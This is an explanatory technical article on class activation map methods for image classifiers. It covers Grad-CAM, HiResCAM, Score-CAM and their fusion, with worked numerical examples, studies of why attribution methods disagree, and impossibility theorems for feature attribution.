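# Combining several class activation maps into one explanation, and choosing a faithful map

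## How do Grad-CAM, Score-CAM and related methods make a map?

A class activation map, or CAM, is a heatmap that explains one decision of an image classifier. It assigns each region of the image a number for how much that region contributed to the model's score for one class, and shows the numbers as colours over the image, usually red for high and blue for low. CAMs are a type of saliency map, which rates how important each part of an input is to a model's output. People use them mainly to catch models that are right for the wrong reason. Classifiers have recognised horses by a copyright watermark and pneumonia by a metal token on the X-ray, and *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) cites both cases to show why such tools matter.

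The first CAM method dates from 2016, and there are now dozens. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers that propose, refine or analyse such methods. Given the same model, image and class, these methods often produce different heatmaps. One response is to merge several heatmaps, called component maps, into a single fused map. The simplest way is to multiply each component map by a number, called its fusion weight, and add up the results.

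Whether the fused map is an improvement depends on whether the goal is faithfulness or localisation. Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the model used, and localisation is the degree to which it falls on the object or lesion that people have annotated. Draelos and Carin point out that if a model identifies trains by the tracks, a correct explanation highlights the tracks and will look wrong to anyone who expected the train. A fused map can therefore match the annotations better but reflect the model less faithfully. To judge whether that has happened, one has to know what went into the component maps.

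### From an image to a coarse grid

A convolutional classifier passes an image through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small arrays of learned numbers that slide over the layer's input and respond strongly wherever the input matches them. One filter's responses form a grid called a feature map, or channel. Early filters respond to edges and patches of colour, while later ones respond to something more like parts of objects. After the last convolutional layer, the network condenses the feature maps into one number per class, called the class score. A function called softmax usually turns these scores into probabilities.

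The network shrinks the grid several times as it processes the image. VGG-16, a 2014 classifier that much of this literature uses for its tests, takes in 224 by 224 pixels. Its last convolutional layer produces 512 feature maps of 14 by 14 cells, so each cell stands for a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Most methods still build their maps from this layer. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) argued that it offers the best compromise between meaning and position, because the fully connected layers that follow discard the spatial arrangement. Their maps became worse at telling one class from another when they used shallower layers.

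Software stretches the grid to image size by bilinear interpolation, which fills the pixels between cell centres with intermediate values, and lays it over the picture. This step gives a typical CAM its soft, cloudy look, which carries no information about the model. On VGG-16, about 50,000 coloured pixels are interpolated from 196 numbers. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a map cannot resolve anything finer than one cell of its layer. No choice of weights at that layer can improve this resolution.

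Nearly all the methods then use one formula:

L(p) = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p) )

Here p is a location on the grid, Aₖ(p) is the value of the k-th feature map at p, and wₖ is the weight of channel k for the class in question. The sum runs over all channels, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to keep only the evidence in favour of a class. They reasoned that negative values probably belong to other classes in the picture, and without the ReLU their maps sometimes also highlighted those classes.

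The image and the layer determine the feature maps, so a method only has to estimate how much weight to give each one. Eshghi and colleagues find that most of the papers in their review differ in how they estimate this weight, as well as in their choice of layer and test. The weight may be one number for the whole channel or, as Poppi, Cornia and colleagues note in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021), a separate number for every location. This distinction matters more than most of the refinements that have led to newly named methods.

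### One weight per channel, from the gradient

The original CAM takes its weights wₖ directly from the classifier. It works only for networks that end by averaging each feature map over all its locations (global average pooling) and computing the class score as a sum of those averages weighted by wₖ. Other networks have to be given this ending and retrained, which can reduce accuracy. Selvaraju and colleagues list a top-1 classification error of 33.4% for a VGG-16 rebuilt in this way, against 30.4% for the ordinary one.

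Grad-CAM removes the restriction with the help of the gradient. For each cell of each feature map, the gradient is the rate at which the class score would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. Write it Gₖ(p). A network computes all these rates together in a single backward pass, the same operation that it performs in training. Grad-CAM then takes the plain average over the Z cells of the channel:

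wₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ Gₖ(p)

Grad-CAM runs the image forward through the network, backpropagates the chosen class's score to the chosen layer, averages each channel's gradients into a weight, and puts the weights into the formula above. It applies to any network whose output is differentiable, including networks that caption images or answer questions about them.

Grad-CAM++, a variant from 2018, set out to do better when an image contains several objects of the same class. It takes a weighted sum of the gradients, and only of the positive ones:

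wₖ = Σₚ aₖ(p) · ReLU(Gₖ(p))

The coefficients aₖ(p) are derived using second and third derivatives, but implementations use a simpler expression, which Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, reduce to aₖ(p) = 1 / (2 + Sₖ Gₖ(p)), where Sₖ is the sum of all values in channel k. For a sample image in VGG-16, they found that Sₖ Gₖ(p) mostly lay between −0.2 and 0.15, and the coefficients between about 0.48 and 0.53. Ten thousand further images gave similar results, apart from rare outliers where the denominator came close to zero and the coefficient rose to half a million or fell below minus one million. Because the coefficient is nearly always about one half, and rescaling the map removes constant factors, Grad-CAM++ is in effect Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero.

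They also object that Grad-CAM++ derives a large number of coefficients from one equation per class. Grad-CAM++ does usually outscore Grad-CAM, but the elaborate part of the method doesn't seem to be the reason. The same could be true of other methods in the literature.

XGrad-CAM, which Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, proposed, starts from two requirements. Sensitivity asks that the importance of a channel match the change in the score when one removes it, and conservation asks that the values in the map add up to the score. The weight that comes closest to meeting both is again an average of the gradient, but one in which each location counts in proportion to its activation, a formula that *Cluster-CAM* (2023) sets beside the others:

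wₖ = (1/Sₖ) Σₚ Aₖ(p) Gₖ(p)

A steep gradient in a cell where the filter found nothing no longer affects the weight.

### One weight per location

All three gradient methods above reduce a channel's gradients to a single number. Draelos and Carin showed what goes missing. Multiplying a feature map by one number can brighten it, dim it or flip its sign as a whole, but the pattern stays as it was. If the gradient is positive in one corner and negative in another, the average hides this, and the map may highlight a place that lowered the score. Their method, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell:

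L(p) = ReLU( Σₖ Gₖ(p) Aₖ(p) )

If a network ends in exactly one fully connected layer, the HiResCAM values before the ReLU provably add up to the class score, apart from a constant. That layer multiplies every cell of every feature map by its own weight and adds up the results. The gradient at a cell therefore equals that cell's weight, and each product Gₖ(p)Aₖ(p) is one term of the sum, so each value before the ReLU is the contribution of one location to the score. This guarantee holds only at the last convolutional layer of such networks. Neither HiResCAM nor Grad-CAM has any guarantee on VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers after its convolutions.

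In experiments on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects, Grad-CAM did slightly better than HiResCAM at finding the objects, although its maps are less faithful. Average overlap with the outlines was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM on one network, and 29.4% and 28.9% on the other. Paid raters who saw 250 pairs of maps side by side judged Grad-CAM's, for most classes, to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the labelled object. Choosing a map by overlap or by eye would therefore have favoured the less faithful method. A classifier tends to rely on small, distinctive details, and Grad-CAM spreads the highlighted area, so its map often covers more of the object.

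LayerCAM, from 2021, also works cell by cell but discards negative gradients before it adds up the channels. *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022), which applies the method to sound, writes it as

L(p) = ReLU( Σₖ ReLU(Gₖ(p)) Aₖ(p) )

In HiResCAM, but not in LayerCAM, evidence against the class in one channel can cancel evidence for it in another at the same location. LayerCAM is designed to produce maps from shallower layers, which have finer grids, and these maps can then be added together. For much the same reason, *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of wildlife monitoring, used HiResCAM and LayerCAM on aerial photographs in which the animals are small and often half hidden.

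Grad-CAM and HiResCAM can be seen as two ends of one scale. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues arrange the gradients in a table with a row for each location and a column for each channel. HiResCAM uses the table unchanged. Grad-CAM replaces every column with its mean, which assumes that a channel matters equally everywhere. That assumption is tolerable when the object fills the frame, but poor when the object is, say, a small tumour that occupies only a few locations. Their own method falls between the two because it keeps only the few strongest patterns in the table, which it finds using a singular value decomposition.

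### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers for a layer with two feature maps, each two by two cells, in a network that ends in one fully connected layer.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map A₁ | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient G₁ | −1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature map A₂ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Gradient G₂ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Grad-CAM weights each channel by the average of its gradients. Channel 1 gets a weight of (−1 + 3 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1 and channel 2 gets (1 − 1 + 0 + 2)/4 = 0.5, so the map is A₁ + 0.5A₂. Its values are 4 at the top left (the brightest cell), 2 + 1 = 3 at the top right, 0 at the bottom left and 2 at the bottom right.

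HiResCAM multiplies the activations by the gradients cell by cell and adds the two channels. The top left is 4 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −4, the top right is 2 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 4, the bottom left is 0, and the bottom right is 0 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 8. After the ReLU, the top left is 0 and the bottom right is the brightest cell.

The two maps contradict each other about the top left, and in this network we can calculate which is right. The class score is −4 + 4 + 0 + 8 = 8, plus a constant, so the top left lowered the score by four points. Grad-CAM paints it the deepest red because the −1 in the first gradient map is averaged with three positive numbers, and the result is positive. Two of those three numbers belong to cells where the filter did not respond at all. Replacing each gradient map with its average retains only 5 of the 18 units in the two maps, measured by the sum of squares.

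### When Grad-CAM and HiResCAM are the same map

On many popular networks this quarrel cannot arise. Consider a layer that feeds directly into global average pooling, followed by one fully connected layer. The class score is

y = Σₖ vₖ · (1/Z) Σₚ Aₖ(p) + constant

where vₖ is the classifier's weight for channel k. Raise any one cell of channel k by a small amount and the score changes by vₖ/Z times that amount, no matter which cell it was. The gradient is therefore the same number all over the channel. The average of a constant is that constant, so Grad-CAM's single weight equals HiResCAM's weight at every location, and both maps come out as (1/Z) Σₖ vₖ Aₖ(p). This is the original CAM up to the factor 1/Z, which vanishes when software rescales the map. Draelos and Carin give the proof and name ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as networks of this type. To compare the two methods at all, they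 had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling.

XGrad-CAM also gives the same map as Grad-CAM at this layer, because a weighted average of a constant is that constant, so Poppi and colleagues left it out of their tests on ResNets. LayerCAM and the positive-gradient form of Grad-CAM++ give the same map as each other, since both weight each channel by vₖ where vₖ is positive and by zero elsewhere. Someone who finds that six gradient-based maps broadly agree at the last layer of a ResNet-50 has therefore compared only two distinct maps. Averaging Grad-CAM with HiResCAM at that layer changes nothing, because the two maps are identical. At earlier layers, further convolutions lie between the feature maps and the pooling, so the gradients vary from cell to cell and the methods give different maps.

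### Weights from running the model again

A gradient describes how the score responds to a very small change, so it can mislead about larger ones. When the model is already close to certain of its answer, the gradient of the probability may also nearly vanish. Eshghi and colleagues give this saturation as one of the main reasons for a second family of methods, which change the input or a layer, run the model again and see how the output changes.

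Score-CAM, first posted in 2019, uses each feature map as a mask. It enlarges channel k to image size, rescales its values to the range from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by the result, so that only the regions where the filter responded stay visible. It then runs the masked image through the network and uses the class score as the weight wₖ in the usual weighted sum. Accounts of the method differ slightly. *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* uses the masked score itself, while Poppi and colleagues subtract the score of a baseline input.

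In the worked example, channel 1 rescales to 1 at the top left, 0.5 at the top right and 0 along the bottom. Used as a mask, it shows the top left quarter of the image in full, the top right at half brightness and the rest black. Suppose the model gives the class a probability of 0.3 on this masked image and 0.6 on the image masked by channel 2. The Score-CAM map is then 0.3 A₁ + 0.6 A₂, which is 1.2 at the top left, 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8 at the top right, 0 at the bottom left and 2.4 at the bottom right. If the two probabilities were swapped, the top left would be brightest. Subtracting a baseline of 0.1 from each of the original probabilities lowers the top left from 50% of the map's maximum to 40%.

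One drawback of the rescaling is that it gives a channel that barely responded a mask as strong as that of a channel that responded far more. A later variant, ScoreCAM++, mainly changes how the method normalises and gates the activations. This sharply improved the scores in the comparison that Eshghi and colleagues reproduce from its paper.

Ablation-CAM instead sets channel k to zero inside the network, without changing the image, and uses the fall in the class score as the channel's weight. In the example, zeroing channel 1 removes its contribution of −4 + 6 = 2, and zeroing channel 2 removes −2 + 8 = 6. XGrad-CAM divides these same sums by each channel's total activation. Both channels happen to have a total activation of 6 here, so the two methods give maps of the same shape.

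Group-CAM saves time. It gathers similar feature maps into groups, as Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, describe it, makes one mask from each group, and combines the group masks M₁, M₂ and so on, each with the score s of the image that it masked:

L(p) = ReLU( Σ s · M(p) ), summed over the groups

The table shows the example's results for the methods that weight individual channels, with each map scaled so that its brightest cell is 1. The Grad-CAM++ row uses the positive-gradient form because the example's invented numbers are far larger than the values for which the method's coefficients are close to one half.

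| Method | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 |
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| LayerCAM | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Score-CAM (assumed scores) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.00 |

Only the two methods with a weight per location keep the top left dark. The others scale all of channel 1 by a single weight, and since that channel peaks at the top left, any positive weight puts some heat there.

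Eigen-CAM, another method often used in fused maps, takes the first principal component of the activations, which is the pattern that accounts for the most variation in them, and shows how strongly each location expresses it. The calculation doesn't use the class, so an image gets the same map for "cat" as for "dog". Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues replaced the weights of the classifier's head with random ones and found that maps made from activations alone barely changed.

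RISE covers the image with thousands of random masks, records the class score each time, and adds up the masks, weighting each by its score. It doesn't need feature maps or any other access to the inside of the model.

### What each map costs

The original CAM needs only one forward pass because its weights are already in the classifier. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, XGrad-CAM, HiResCAM and LayerCAM each need one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the chosen layer; they differ only in how they use the gradients. Eigen-CAM needs only a forward pass and a matrix decomposition.

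Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM need an extra forward pass for every channel, which means 512 passes at the last layer of VGG-16 and 2,048 at that of ResNet-50. Ablation-CAM's passes can start from the chosen layer, since nothing before it changes. Graphics processors handle many masked images at once, so running time grows by less than the number of passes. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues measured Score-CAM at roughly eight times the running time of gradient methods on their equipment. Group-CAM needs one pass per group, so sorting 512 channels into 32 groups would reduce the passes from 512 to 32. RISE needs one pass per random mask. A fused map takes at least as much computation as all its components together, which in practice is about as much as the slowest component takes alone.

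### What can be combined

The most obvious maps to combine are those from different methods. *MetaCAM* (Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues, 2023) combines up to eleven of them, and Fusion-CAM, by Dekdegue and colleagues, combines a gradient-based map with a masking-based one (Grad-CAM and Score-CAM in their tests). When Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM, they also multiplied its map, pixel by pixel, by the output of Guided Backpropagation, an older technique that shows fine detail but hardly distinguishes between classes. The product, Guided Grad-CAM, looked sharp and specific. Draelos and Carin recount that it later failed a test that plain Grad-CAM passed, because it still produced convincing pictures after the testers had randomised the model's parameters.

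In the worked example's table, Grad-CAM's values for the four cells are 1.00, 0.75, 0 and 0.50, and Score-CAM's are 0.50, 0.75, 0 and 1.00. Grad-CAM's highest value is in the first cell and Score-CAM's is in the fourth. Averaging the two maps gives 0.75, 0.75, 0 and 0.75. The combined map therefore shows three cells as equally important, including the one that counted against the class.

One can also combine maps from different layers, as LayerCAM was designed to do, to get both the fine grid of an early layer and the class-specific content of a late one. According to the review by Eshghi and colleagues, Augmented Grad-CAM instead uses one method and one layer, and merges the maps of several transformed copies of the same image.

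Two kinds of channel weight can also be merged even earlier, before a map is made. FD-CAM combines Grad-CAM's gradient weights with weights obtained by switching groups of channels on and off. Dekdegue and colleagues criticise its rule for combining them as tuned for performance and not derived from any principle. If two methods each give one weight per channel at the same layer, averaging their weights gives the same map as averaging their maps before ReLU and rescaling. For example, if Grad-CAM's weights are 1 and 0.5 and Score-CAM's are 0.3 and 0.6, the averaged weights are 0.65 and 0.55, and 0.65 A₁ + 0.55 A₂ is the mean of the two maps before ReLU and rescaling. Such a fusion is still a CAM with one weight wₖ per channel, so it can't produce a map that a suitable choice of wₖ couldn't.

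Maps for different classes can also be combined. *FM-G-CAM* (Rammuni Silva and Bird, 2023) computes a Grad-CAM map without the ReLU for each of the model's top predictions, five in the paper. At every location, it keeps the value of the strongest class and sets the others to zero. It then divides the whole stack by its L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), applies the ReLU, and produces one image with a colour for each class. The image shows which regions support each of the top classes, whereas the other fusions all try to explain a single class better. Where two classes draw on the same region almost equally, the image shows only the stronger one.

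## Why do maps of the same prediction disagree?

Maps of the same prediction can disagree for three reasons. The methods may measure different quantities. They may measure the same quantity with some error, because they sample at random or rely on an approximation. Or they may use different settings, such as the layer, the baseline (the content that stands in for missing parts of the image), the normalisation or the colour scale. Averaging can reduce random error, and matching the settings removes the differences they cause, but neither resolves disagreement between methods that measure different quantities.

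### A model with several right answers

Take a classifier that looks at two patches of an image, A and B, and computes the score

y = min(1, A + B)

Each patch holds between 0 and 1 units of evidence, and the score stops rising at 1. Suppose patch A shows a dog's face and patch B shows its tail, and either alone is enough to bring the model's score to 1, so A = B = 1. How important is patch A?

The gradient for A is 0, because A + B is already 2 and a slight change leaves the score at 1. Removing only A also leaves the score unchanged, since B still gives min(1, 0 + 1) = 1. Showing A with B blanked out gives the full score of 1. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages what A adds to the score over every order of adding the patches to a blank image. A adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is one half.

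Each number is the correct answer to a different question. Their average, 0.375, is not "the" importance of A, because it is not the answer to any of the four questions and would fall to 0.3 if someone included a second method based on removal.

CAM methods differ in much the same way. Grad-CAM takes its weights from gradients, Ablation-CAM from removing channels, and Score-CAM from showing the model one part of the image at a time. If each patch activated a separate channel, Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM would both produce a blank map here, while Score-CAM would highlight both patches.

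The answers also differ when the patches are unequal. In the table, A stays at 1 but B drops to 0.5, so the score is still 1. The table also includes Integrated Gradients, which fades the image in from blank and sums the gradients along the way.

| Quantity | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in score when removed | 0.50 | 0 |
| Score when shown alone | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Shapley value | 0.75 | 0.25 |
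| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both divide the whole score between the patches, but they divide it differently. The maps still disagree after each is rescaled so that its brightest patch is 1. Patch B then gets 0 from removal, 0.5 from being shown alone, 0.33 from its Shapley value and 0.5 from Integrated Gradients.

Maps can also disagree because they compare the predicted class with different classes, or with none. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) separates maps that explain one class from maps that explain why the model chose one class over another. For example, fur texture may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the model chose "dog" over "cat".

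### Error and settings

Random error is easiest to see in RISE, which gives a slightly different map each time it draws new random masks. Using more masks makes the difference smaller. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM involve no random draws, so rerunning either one reproduces its earlier map, including any error.

One can instead disturb the image slightly. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026) added noise, specks and blur like those of a poor microscope to blood cell images, which classifiers then checked for malaria. They tested Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. No method was robust, and the explanations became less reliable at noise levels where the predictions were still accurate. The maps may still have been correct, since a model may reach the same answer from different evidence once the image is noisy.

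The baseline setting can matter as much as the choice of method. In the example with A = B = 1, suppose that blurring a patch removes only half of its evidence. With both patches blurred, the score is already min(1, 0.5 + 0.5) = 1, so showing A sharply adds nothing, whereas against a black background it added 1. For this reason, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count the baseline among the choices that define what a method measures, and they hold that no method is free of such assumptions.

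The same map can look different depending on how it is normalised. If three cells have the values 4, 5 and 6, dividing by the maximum gives 0.67, 0.83 and 1, so all three look warm. Rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1 gives 0, 0.5 and 1, so the first cell turns deep blue. With either method, the colours no longer show the absolute strength of the evidence, so a map with a peak of 0.01 can look as vivid as one with a peak of 10.

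Thresholds and grid resolution also affect how maps compare. *endoExplain* (2026), an audit of a colonoscopy classifier, compared five CAM methods and kept the brightest 20% of pixels in each map. In 1,233 of 6,000 maps, pixels on either side of the cut had identical values, so an arbitrary rule decided which of them counted as important. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, warns that a method working on a 7 by 7 grid can score as more concentrated than a pixel-level method just because its grid is coarser.

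### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) began *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* by interviewing 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies about what they count as disagreement between explanations. Of these, 22 almost always applied several explanation methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) said disagreement was a familiar problem. All but one thought the raw values from different methods were not comparable. Instead, they compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

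From these answers Krishna and colleagues built six measures. The simplest compares the k most important features in each explanation:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. The other two measures compare how the explanations order any chosen set of features. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

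In the previous section's worked example, Grad-CAM's two brightest cells were the top left and top right, and Score-CAM's were the bottom right and top right. The two maps share only the top right cell, which is second in both lists, so feature agreement and rank agreement are both 0.5. Over all four cells, rank correlation is 0.2 and pairwise rank agreement is 0.5. HiResCAM and Score-CAM have the same top two cells in the same order, so they score a perfect 1 on the top-k measures. But HiResCAM leaves the top left cell dark while Score-CAM gives it half the maximum, which shows that top-k measures can miss a real disagreement. The sign measures add nothing for most CAMs, because the ReLU has removed the negative values.

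Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, none of them a CAM method, on eight models ranging from logistic regression to the image classifier ResNet-18. Their four datasets contained criminal defendants' records, loan applications, news articles and photographs. Two of the methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, perturb the input and fit a simple model to the results. The other four were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input), Integrated Gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the input.

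On the defendants' records, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with gradient times input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly. One would expect this, because the first pair measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, while the second estimates how much the feature contributed. Random error is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because the experimenters ran the sampling methods until the results settled or used far more samples than usual.

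Disagreement was worse on the news articles, where most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. On the photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP over superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels, but only 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad over single pixels. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the size of the units matters. That is plausible, but the two comparisons also involve different methods, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap is due to the units.

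In a second study of how people resolve disagreements, 25 participants saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction and said which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons were that one method was inherently better, for example because its theory was sounder or its paper newer. Another third were that one explanation matched their intuition, a criterion that favours plausible explanations over faithful ones.

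Fourteen of the participants had encountered the problem in their own work. Seven used a personal rule, such as picking a favourite method; five had no way to resolve it; and two used a measure such as fidelity. The paper's summary states that 86% (12 of these 14) relied on arbitrary rules or did not know what to do.

### Simulated data with known effects

Real data can't show which of two disagreeing methods is right, because nobody knows the true importance of each feature. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, therefore generated tables of data from a formula of their own:

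Y = β₀ + β₁g(X₁) + … + βₚg(Xₚ) + noise

The true effect of feature j in each case is βⱼg(Xⱼ), where g may be linear or nonlinear. They trained neural networks on such data, usually with 12 features and 200 repetitions, and measured the correlation between each method's attributions and the true effects over 1,000 test cases.

Plain gradients and SmoothGrad failed, and their correlations for continuous features scattered around zero. Gradient times input did well on linear effects and much worse on nonlinear ones. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which both compare the input with a baseline, recovered the effects well when the baseline was each feature's average. Methods that approximate Shapley values by using many baselines also recovered the effects well and were generally the most accurate for weak effects.

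The methods ranked differently when Koenen and Wright made only half of 20 features relevant and tested which methods could tell the relevant ones from the rest. For linear effects, the plain gradient was almost perfect, and methods with a single baseline did noticeably worse. A gradient can show that a model depends on a feature without showing how much the feature contributed in a particular case.

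In Koenen and Wright's introductory example, one feature has an average of 2 and adds its own value to the outcome. When the feature equals 2, its gradient is 1, its contribution relative to zero is 2, and its contribution relative to the average is 0. The feature is therefore important or irrelevant depending on the baseline. Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement and that most methods otherwise give similar results.

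This conclusion probably goes too far for image classifiers. Correlation ignores shifts and changes of scale, so two methods can correlate perfectly over many cases and still rank the features of one case differently. The simulated effects are also additive, and in an additive model, removing a feature, showing it alone and computing its Shapley value all give the same number once the baseline is fixed. The three numbers differ for min(1, A + B) because the effect of one patch depends on the other, and Koenen and Wright acknowledge that they left such interactions out. They also tested only fully connected networks, and no CAMs.

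### What the theorems rule out

Two theoretical results from 2022 give reason to doubt that a better method would end the disagreement, though neither was developed specifically for CAMs.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common methods, including the six that Krishna and colleagues tested, all fit a simple function to the model's behaviour around the input. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they score the fit. The paper's "no free lunch" theorem shows that however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another in which its worst error is at least d. Here d is the smallest worst-case error that any function of the same simple kind could achieve over all possible inputs.

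In the example of the two patches, the best linear function is 0.25 + 0.5(A + B), which is wrong by at most 0.25, so d = 0.25. Near A = B = 1, the gradient describes the model as a constant 1, which is exactly right nearby but wrong by 1 for a blank image. The theorem assumes very little about the model, but it is informative only if d is above zero, which means the model is more complicated than the explanation. If the model is itself linear, d is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere.

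Han and colleagues place Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ outside this framework because they say such methods can give attributions that don't depend on the model. That is hard to reconcile with the test in which Grad-CAM's maps changed when the testers randomised the model's parameters. Either way, the theorem doesn't cover Grad-CAM. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM are not among the eight methods either, but the general lesson still seems to apply to them, because one number per location can't describe how a complicated model responds to every possible change.

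*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in a journal in 2024) examines what a user can infer from an attribution about the model's behavior near the input. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

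The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of possible models includes simple piecewise linear functions, as the class of ordinary neural networks does. Under these assumptions, no test based only on the attribution is guaranteed to beat random guessing about the model's local behaviour.

A model with a single feature shows why. Suppose two models both output 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1. Completeness requires an attribution of 1 − 0 = 1 for both, even if one model's output is rising at x = 1 and the other's, having peaked earlier, is falling. The user therefore can't determine from the attribution whether increasing x would raise the output. The gradient does show this, at least for small enough changes, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it succeeds at one such task where complete and linear methods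 may fail.

The proof constructs models for which every complete and linear method gives the same attribution, whatever the local behaviour is. Several such methods can therefore agree perfectly and still reveal nothing about that behaviour. Fusing them by averaging, with fixed weights that add up to 1, doesn't help, because the average is also complete and linear.

The theorem describes the worst case, and the methods might do better on a trained network. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on some of the tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on the three image datasets. However, the experiments included no CAMs, and the image tests concerned single pixels, whereas CAMs highlight regions.

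Grad-CAM and Score-CAM are not complete in general, so the theorem doesn't cover them. HiResCAM comes closest, because its values add up to the class score, apart from a constant, when the network ends in one fully connected layer. But that layer is linear, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that most methods describe linear models correctly. HiResCAM therefore shows exactly how the final feature maps produce the score, and the theorem doesn't contradict this. However, the earlier layers are not linear, so changing the pixels under a bright cell won't necessarily change the score in the expected way.

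The theorem limits what one can learn from a certain kind of attribution, even when all methods of that kind agree. It does not prove that methods must disagree, although Sarpong and Commey summarise it that way. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches the compatible conclusion that common explanations give a user no new information about an arbitrary model, but become informative if the user can assume that the model is simple or robust.

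*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof starts from the fact that equally good models can rely on different features, so it is more relevant to whether a ranking would stay the same after retraining than to why two maps of one model differ.

### Disagreement among CAM methods on images

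Few studies directly measure how much CAM methods disagree, and some of the measurements are hard to interpret. In their malaria study, Kanamugire and Djoumessi found that Grad-CAM and Score-CAM consistently highlighted the regions that matter for diagnosis. Two maps can both highlight these regions and still differ in their outlines or brightest spots, so this result doesn't show how closely the methods agree.

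*Enhancing Cross-Grade Generalization in Banana Variety Classification* (2026) calls the agreement between Grad-CAM and Score-CAM "moderate and inconsistent". It uses intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. For one variety and grade, the paper lists an IoU of 0.375 for Grad-CAM and 0.017 for Score-CAM. Comparing the two maps with each other would give a single IoU, so these figures must compare each map with something else, and they don't measure how far the two methods agree.

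*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) found that Grad-CAM maps of the same image correlated only moderately between architectures, and much less than within one architecture. Different networks may rely on different parts of an image, so their maps can differ even if every map is faithful.

Agreement can be just as misleading, because two methods that both highlight the most conspicuous object, whatever the class, will agree without explaining why the model preferred one class. *CASE* (2025) compared each method's maps for the model's top two classes by measuring how much their brightest 5% of features overlapped. Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM often failed to distinguish the two classes, especially on ResNet and VGG networks.

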